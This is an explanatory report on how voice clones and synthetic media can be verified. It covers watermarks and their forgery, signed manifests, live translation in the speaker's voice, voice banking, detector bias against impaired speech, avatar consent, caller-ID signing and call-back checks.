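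According to Young and colleagues, someone who knows how the watermarking works may be able to add a mark of their choice, and someone with a marked recording may be able to transfer its mark to another one. They call a transfer difficult but not impossible, especially with machine learning. The detector would then read a valid identifier in the second recording, even though it belonged to the first.

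Chernin and Fetaya, Wu and colleagues, and several others have published their watermarking software, which lets other researchers test it. But if anyone can write any number into a recording, the number isn't proof of who wrote it. A company could keep its own trained version secret, though secrecy is weaker protection than a signature that only one key can produce.

A watermark that survives damage may still be open to forgery. Chen and colleagues give the example of a system that marks both human and synthetic speech, where an attacker could add a "real" mark to a recording that already has a "synthetic" one, and both might be readable. The tests by Juvela, Chernin and Fetaya, and Wu and colleagues measured whether genuine marks survive, not how often someone can forge one, so high scores on them don't show that a licence number in a watermark is genuine.

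A mark that survives heavy editing can also mislead even if nobody forges it. Suppose someone cuts words from a licensed audiobook and rearranges them into an endorsement. CRAW's detector can read its mark from a twentieth of a clip, so the licence number might survive in the new recording. The number would correctly identify the audiobook as the source, but the narrator never agreed to the endorsement.

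### Using a mark to find a lost manifest

A hash can catch both the transferred mark and the rearranged audiobook. Young and colleagues describe a system in which the company that generates a recording signs a manifest, keeps a copy in a database and adds a watermark that points to that copy. If a platform strips the manifest, a checker can read the mark, find the stored copy and compare its hash with the audio's.

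The system also uses a fingerprint, a code computed from the general features of a recording, so that similar recordings have similar codes. Unlike a watermark, a fingerprint adds nothing to the sound. Young and colleagues listed 60 combinations of results from the three methods. Only 20 give high confidence, and all 20 require a manifest whose hash matches the file.

| Manifest in the file | Stored manifest found through the watermark | Stored manifest found through the fingerprint | Result |
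|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | Hash matches | Hash matches | A match, with high confidence |
| Present, but its hash doesn't match | Hash matches | Hash matches | A match, with high confidence |
| Missing | Hash doesn't match | Hash doesn't match | Modified, with low confidence |

In the first row, the recording has lost its manifest but its content is unchanged. The mark leads to the stored copy, and the hash confirms that this is the recording the company signed. In the second, somebody has probably replaced the manifest, and the mark leads back to the original. In the third, the mark and the fingerprint suggest where the recording came from, but it has changed since. Young and colleagues warn that a small edit can change a recording's meaning without changing its fingerprint.

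The reasoning applies to audio as well as images because a hash works on any file, but the case in the third row will be much more common for shared audio. If a video site recompresses Nadia's Spanish lecture, its copy might still lead to the dubbing service's manifest, but only with low confidence.

This limits how much a more durable mark can help. Any codec changes the hash, so audio in the high-confidence rows has not been through a codec since the company signed it, and even an older mark should be readable. Durable marks like CRAW are useful mainly in the third row, where they provide leads. Young and colleagues recommend showing only high-confidence results to the public and the rest to investigators. With a lead, the narrator could reasonably ask a cloning service whose account made a recording.

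High confidence in a file's history does not establish that the voice owner gave permission. Young and colleagues assume that the company generated and signed the recording on secure servers, which makes its technical statements more believable, but none of the 60 combinations includes a check with the voice owner.

### When the mark and the manifest disagree

A file's watermark can identify it as AI-generated while its manifest, though valid, describes human editing. In *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking*, Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) produced this conflict with 500 AI-generated images. They gave each image two versions of a signed manifest, one that disclosed the use of AI and one that mentioned only editing. Both versions passed the cryptographic checks, because C2PA doesn't require signers to disclose that AI made the content.

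A public checking website described the second version as edited by a person and didn't mention AI. Its only warning was that the researchers' certificate wasn't recognized, which a trusted certificate would have prevented. The website didn't check for watermarks.

Nemecek and colleagues then tested the simple remedy of comparing the manifest with the watermark. The method classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including 1,500 that had misleading manifests and had been through everyday changes such as compression and cropping. The perfect score is partly due to easy conditions, since the researchers used one very durable watermark, controlled both the signing and the detection, and tested only images.

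The checking order that Young and colleagues propose could miss this conflict, because they see no need to check the watermark if the file's own manifest is valid and its hash matches. Their 60 combinations, which they say aren't exhaustive, don't include a file that passes this first check while its watermark leads to a stored manifest for different content. Nemecek and colleagues' results are a good reason to read the watermark every time.

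A checker can also mistake genuine media for AI-generated media. Young and colleagues describe someone who makes a trivial AI edit to a genuine photo to give it an AI watermark. A checker that reads only the mark would then label the whole photo as AI-generated. The same could happen to a genuine interview after an AI tool replaced one word. AudioSeal can reduce this problem because its detector locates the marked parts of a recording. A detailed manifest could also help by listing what the tool changed.

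A conflict between the mark and the manifest shows that the file's recorded history is incomplete or false, but not that the clone is unauthorized. The technician who edited Nadia's dub might have used software that recorded the cuts but not the AI speech, even though Nadia had agreed to the dub.

Nemecek and colleagues consider a lost watermark more dangerous than one that conflicts with the manifest, because a lost watermark can't show that the manifest is misleading. The watermarks in their test images survived every change. Speech often loses its watermark when it passes through a neural codec, so comparing the watermark with the manifest would probably catch fewer false histories in audio than it did in images.

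## Translation, assistive speech, avatars and phone calls

A live translation service receives the voice owner's speech at the moment it makes the clone, so it can determine which account supplied the speech and whether that user agreed.

### Live translation in the speaker's own voice

Google Meet, a video-call service, can play a translation over a participant's words in a voice like theirs. The feature reached business customers in February 2026, and Google (2026) explains that copying each speaker's tone helps the others tell who is talking. According to Google's *Learn about Speech Translation*, it works like this:

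1. A participant with an eligible account turns translation on, and a badge appears on everyone's screen.
2. Each participant chooses the language they speak and the one they want to hear.
3. The first time, each participant must also allow Meet to translate their voice. They can withdraw this permission at any time.
4. When someone talks, the others hear the translation a few seconds later. A symbol on the speaker's picture tells them to wait until it has finished.

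This permission is much narrower than the audiobook narrator's. It covers only what the speaker says in the meeting. Google saves no audio, and the translation doesn't work in recordings or live streams. A mistranslation can still make the clone say something the speaker didn't mean.

Interpreter, the translation feature in Microsoft Teams, turns speech into English text, translates the text and reads it aloud in either an imitation of the speaker's voice or a stock voice. The employer makes the first choice between the two. The imitation is the default in meetings, and Microsoft's *Manage Interpreter agent for your organization* strongly recommends that administrators keep it. With that default, someone who turns on Interpreter to understand a foreign colleague will also speak to others through a clone unless they change the setting.

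Microsoft had earlier promised that imitating a user's voice would require the user's consent, through a notification or a setting, according to UC Today. Teams may still show that notification, but Microsoft's user instructions describe only a setting that turns on automatically when the employer's policy allows it. Since July 2026, administrators have been able to disable imitation completely, according to a Microsoft notice reposted in itelio's *Microsoft Teams*. The same update gives each speaker a distinct voice in one of Interpreter's modes. If those are stock voices, people can tell speakers apart without hearing clones.

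Google's Pixel 10 phones can also translate ordinary calls in each speaker's voice. The feature is off by default and runs on the phone itself, according to Google's *Use Voice Translate*. According to Engadget's *My favorite Google AI features from the Pixel 10 launch*, both people hear "Call is translated by Google AI in each speaker's voice" at the start of the call.

| | Google Meet | Teams meetings | Pixel phone calls |
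|---|---|---|---|
| How the speaker agrees | Allows translation on first use | Keeps or changes the employer's default | The phone's owner turns it on, and the other person stays on the line |
| What the listener learns | A badge and a symbol mark translated speech | An indicator marks translated speech | A spoken notice mentions AI and the copied voices |
| The original voice | Plays under the translation | Plays under it, at a volume the listener sets | Drops to a lower volume after a few seconds |

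The last column shows the weakest form of agreement. The Pixel also copies the other person's voice, even if they have a different phone, according to Android Central's *How to use Voice Translate during phone calls on the Pixel 10*. A restaurant owner who answers such a call hears one sentence of notice, and the phone then translates their speech in a clone of their voice without waiting for them to agree. The harm is small because the phone stores no audio and translates only what the owner says.

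When a Teams user turns on Interpreter during a call to an ordinary phone number, the person at the other end gets no notification, according to Topedia's *Interpreter Agent is now available in Teams Calls* (2026), an engineer's guide. Voice imitation is off by default for calls, so that person hears an unannounced clone only if the user or their employer has switched it on.

In a Meet call, listeners can learn that the speech is synthetic and which account it comes from, and Google knows that the account's user allowed it. The translation feature doesn't check whether the voice entering the microphone belongs to the account holder. If an impostor joined from a colleague's account and spoke through a voice converter, Meet would translate the cloned speech and show the usual badge. In Teams, driver identification would have little evidence to use, because Teams converts the speech to text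 before synthesizing the translation.

Someone can also record a translated call with another device and post the clip. Google announced a newer translation model in June 2026 and plans to use it in Meet. The model watermarks all its audio, according to Google's *Fluid, natural voice translation with Gemini 3.5 Live Translate*. If the watermark survives, it identifies the clip as AI output, but it doesn't show that the speaker agreed to the translation only for a private meeting.

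### Banking a voice before losing it

Voice banking means recording a voice while its owner can still speak, so that software can reproduce it later. ALS takes away the speech of one in three people diagnosed with it, according to Apple (2023), whose Personal Voice feature has brought voice banking to iPhones, iPads and Macs. The owner makes and uses a clone in three steps:

1. The owner reads randomly chosen prompts aloud. The first version required 150 sentences and about 15 minutes, but since iOS 26 the owner reads only ten prompts, which takes a minute or two, according to 9to5Mac.
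2. The device builds the voice. In the original version, as Apple describes it, this happened overnight on the device itself, while it was locked and charging.
3. The owner types, and the device speaks the words in the cloned voice. This works in phone calls, FaceTime, assistive apps and face-to-face conversation.

Like Hugging Face's consent gate, Personal Voice clones whoever reads the prompts, so people who have already lost their speech can't use it.

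The owner can answer all four questions about a Personal Voice call: the speech is synthetic, it sounds like them, they typed it and they allowed it. A bank clerk taking the call hears only a voice. The caller can say they are ill, but a scammer can say the same. AARP's *How to Clone Your Own Voice on an iPhone* points out that healthy people can use the feature too, so using it doesn't prove that the caller is ill.

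### How often systems reject the wrong people

There seems to be no published test of detectors or voice logins on people who speak through their own clones. Detectors are designed to reject synthetic speech, so they would presumably reject most of these users. The available studies instead examine whether systems mistake the natural speech of people with speech impairments for synthetic speech.

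Stuttering has the largest reported effect on detector error. In *FairSSD*, Yadav, Bhagtani and colleagues (2024) ran six detectors on 21,855 genuine clips of stuttered speech, together with synthetic speech from a standard test set. The average equal error rate was 36.31%, compared with 5.29% when the genuine speech came from fluent speakers in the standard set. At the higher rate, a detector would label about 7,900 of the stuttered clips as synthetic.

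Stuttering may not be the main cause, because the stuttered clips came from a different collection, with different microphones and background noise. On a third collection, of volunteers reading sentences, one of the six detectors labelled every genuine recording as synthetic, whatever the speaker's age or gender. A change of recordings alone can evidently make a detector fail, so a fair test would use the same recording conditions for fluent speakers and people who stutter.

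In *HCFD*, Akhtar, Girish and Singh (2026) passed patients' recordings through seven neural codecs and tested whether detectors could tell the copies from the originals. One detector, trained on mostly healthy speech, correctly classified only 36.7% of English clips from speakers with dysarthria, a loss of control over the muscles used for speech, and 34.2% from speakers with Alzheimer's disease. A detector the researchers designed for the task and trained on patients' speech scored above 96% for both groups.

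These percentages count both synthetic speech accepted as real and real speech rejected as synthetic, and only the second error locks patients out. If the test kept seven synthetic copies for every original, the first detector must have missed at least 58% of the copies from speakers with dysarthria, regardless of how it classified the originals. It would then have accepted too much synthetic speech, and we couldn't tell from its accuracy how often it rejected a real patient.

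The evidence on voice logins is no clearer. In *InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), error rates were about 30% to 33% for speakers with dysarthria and about 32% for a control group. No bank would use a system with error rates this high, and they could hide a real difference between the groups. Five of the twelve models in the benchmark were general speech models with no extra training in telling speakers apart.

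Changes in a person's voice from one recording to the next may matter more than a lasting impairment. Kamel and colleagues also report an average error rate of 8.3% when both recordings were emotionally neutral and 25.6% when one was neutral and the other fearful. A customer who has just discovered a fraud may well sound frightened.

Medical treatment can permanently change a voice. *Behavioral Analysis of Pathological Speaker Embeddings of Patients During Oncological Treatment* (2023) compared recordings of people with oral cancer made before surgery, after surgery and after radiotherapy. False matches between different people were about as common after treatment as before, but the embeddings reflected changes in each patient's voice. A patient who enrolled before an operation could therefore fail to match their own profile afterwards.

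### Who pays for a false rejection

A bank's detector can have a low average error rate and still reject nearly every customer who speaks through a clone. Suppose 100,000 customers each call once, 50 of them speak through clones, and the detector has an error rate of 0.83%, like the best one in Hong and colleagues' test. The detector rejects about 830 of the other customers and nearly all of the 50. Rejecting those 50 raises the overall rejection rate only from 0.83% to 0.88%. Many of the 830 will get through if they try again, but the 50 will probably fail every time.

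A strict detector reduces the bank's fraud losses. But a customer it rejects has to stay on the call longer, travel to a branch (which paralysis may make impossible), or give up privacy by having a relative handle their money. A bank that measures only fraud losses has little reason to notice these problems.

Voice login is also easy to replace. NIST's guidelines for US government services accept a biometric only together with a physical authenticator, such as a registered device. Someone who uses Personal Voice already has an iPhone, iPad or Mac, and could approve a login in the bank's app before the conversation starts. The clerk could then ignore how the caller sounds. A PIN or a typed chat would also work for some people, but customers who can't use their hands need a method that works with eye tracking or face recognition.

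### An avatar from consent to published clip

A talking avatar leaves more records than a phone call, but companies keep most of them private. HeyGen makes avatars that copy a person's face and voice. Suppose a sales director named Priya lets her employer use an avatar of her for training videos.

1. Priya films herself, which gives the software a face and a voice to copy.
2. She records her consent. HeyGen's stated safeguards for custom avatars include consent on live video, a spoken passcode that changes each time, and human review.
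3. A colleague types a script, and the software generates Priya's voice and matching lip movements.
4. HeyGen attaches a C2PA manifest to the finished clip.
5. The employer publishes the clip.

| Question | What a viewer can verify from the original file | What only a company knows |
|---|---|---|
| Is it synthetic? | Yes, if the manifest is intact | |
| Whose voice is it? | Nothing, unless they recognize Priya | HeyGen has her consent video |
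| Who produced it? | HeyGen's software made it | HeyGen knows which account supplied the script |
| Did Priya permit this use? | Nothing | The employer has the agreement with its limits |

A viewer who sees the clip on social media may not even have the manifest. The case in the last row is a problem for HeyGen as well. Its consent video shows that Priya agreed to an avatar, but the restriction to training videos is in her agreement with her employer. If the colleague types an advertisement instead, HeyGen sees a script from an approved account using an approved avatar. Finding the breach would require records from both companies, or a complaint from Priya.

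Actors who license avatars to a shared library have even less control, because they may never meet the customers. In early 2023, videos supporting Burkina Faso's military government used avatars from Synthesia, a London company that had licensed the faces from actors. Synthesia said the videos broke its terms, and it banned the customer. An accurate manifest would have identified Synthesia as the source, and a viewer might have taken that to mean the actors had no objection.

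### What a telephone call can certify

Phone networks deliver sound and call set-up data, not files. A call has no place for a manifest, and a watermark would have to survive the network's compression and reach a phone with a suitable detector. The signature that US phone companies do use, under a system called STIR/SHAKEN, applies to the calling number:

1. The caller's phone company checks what it knows about the customer and the number.
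2. It signs a short token with both phone numbers, the time and a grade. An A means that the company knows the customer and their right to use the number. A B means that it knows the customer but not whether they may use the number. A C means that it knows only where the call entered its network.
3. The token travels with the set-up data. Older network equipment that doesn't use internet technology can lose it.
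4. The recipient's phone company checks the signature and may mark the number as verified.

None of these steps uses the call's audio. A scammer speaking in someone else's voice can get an A when calling from a number they legitimately rent, and a patient who calls from home through a clone can get one too.

The grade can also be wrong. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Joe Biden's voice urged them not to vote. The caller ID showed the number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the calls. Lingo Telecom, which put the calls on the network, had given them an A. It later paid $1 million to settle with the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which fined the political consultant behind the calls $6 million.

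The FCC ruled in February 2024 that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. The Act generally bans calls with an artificial or prerecorded voice unless the person called has agreed, with exceptions such as emergencies. Marketing calls need that agreement in writing. The consent must come from the person called, not the voice owner, so a candidate who uses an authorized clone of their own voice to call voters without their consent can break this law. A company whose customers have agreed to automated calls can comply with it even when using a stolen voice, though it may break other laws.

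The ruling is not fully settled, for two reasons. In June 2025, the Supreme Court decided that federal trial courts don't have to accept the FCC's reading of the Act in civil cases. And in August 2024, the FCC proposed an exemption for people with speech or hearing disabilities who use a synthetic voice to talk by phone, which implies that the ban might otherwise cover a patient who uses a voice clone to call a plumber. The same proposal would require callers to disclose AI-generated voices.

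### OriginStory's microphone

A different approach is to certify human speech at the microphone. OriginStory, a project led by Visar Berisha of Arizona State University, won a Voice Cloning Challenge run by the US Federal Trade Commission. Its microphone has extra sensors that detect signs of human speech production, according to ASU News' *ASU researchers develop special microphone to verify human speech* (2024). One is a radar that picks up movements, such as those of the lungs and vocal folds, while the microphone records the sound. The device then watermarks the recording as human speech, according to ABC15.

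Progress since then has been slower than the spread of cloning software. The State Press' *AI or human?* (2025) reports that Berisha presented the technology at a university seminar in November 2025. He also argued for it in an article for broadcasters, written with Mounir Ibrahim, *Proving what’s authentic for the human ear* (2026). RedTech, a radio trade publication, describes the hardware as still in development for microphones, headsets, laptops and "eventually" phones, so ordinary callers can't use it yet.

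If the microphone works as intended, it can be used to check whether the speech was human when recorded, which is one of the four questions. The singer who imitated Bette Midler would pass, while Casey Harrell, whose voice comes from a loudspeaker, would fail. A translation service might benefit more, since it could confirm that a living person was speaking before it made the clone. The scheme also depends on a watermark, which someone could remove or forge.

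### Calling back and agreeing on a word

A listener can also check who is speaking without judging the voice. In October 2026, McConvey reported in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* that criminals had stolen €95 million from the bank, Fideuram, through AI impersonation. McConvey's headline refers to messaging, but CaraComp's *Deepfake Impersonation* (2026) attributes the fraud partly to voice cloning, so it is unclear how much of it depended on voices. CaraComp, which sells face recognition software, recommends hanging up and calling back on a saved number, making this a written rule at work, and agreeing on a safe word at home.

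Calling back works because the listener chooses the number. An impostor who has copied the voice and faked the displayed number still won't receive the return call, unless they have also taken over the real person's phone line. Asking for a prearranged secret word is quicker and works when the real person is calling from a borrowed phone, but someone may forget the word in an emergency, and anyone who overhears it can use it until the family changes it.

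| Check on a phone call | What it establishes | Can someone who speaks through a clone pass? |
|---|---|---|
| STIR/SHAKEN | A phone company vouches for the number | Yes |
| Anti-spoofing detector | The voice seems human | Rarely |
| OriginStory's microphone | A person spoke into the device | No |
| Call-back | Someone answers at the known number | Yes |
| Prearranged word | The caller knows the secret | Yes |

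A call-back or a safe word shows that the voice owner is probably on the line. In translation and assistive speech, that nearly settles whether the clone is authorized, because the owner is the one using it. It doesn't settle the question when the owner has let someone else speak for them, as when an assistant makes calls in an executive's cloned voice. The assistant might know the safe word without having permission for a particular call. Calling the executive back works better, because the listener can ask whether the executive authorized the call.
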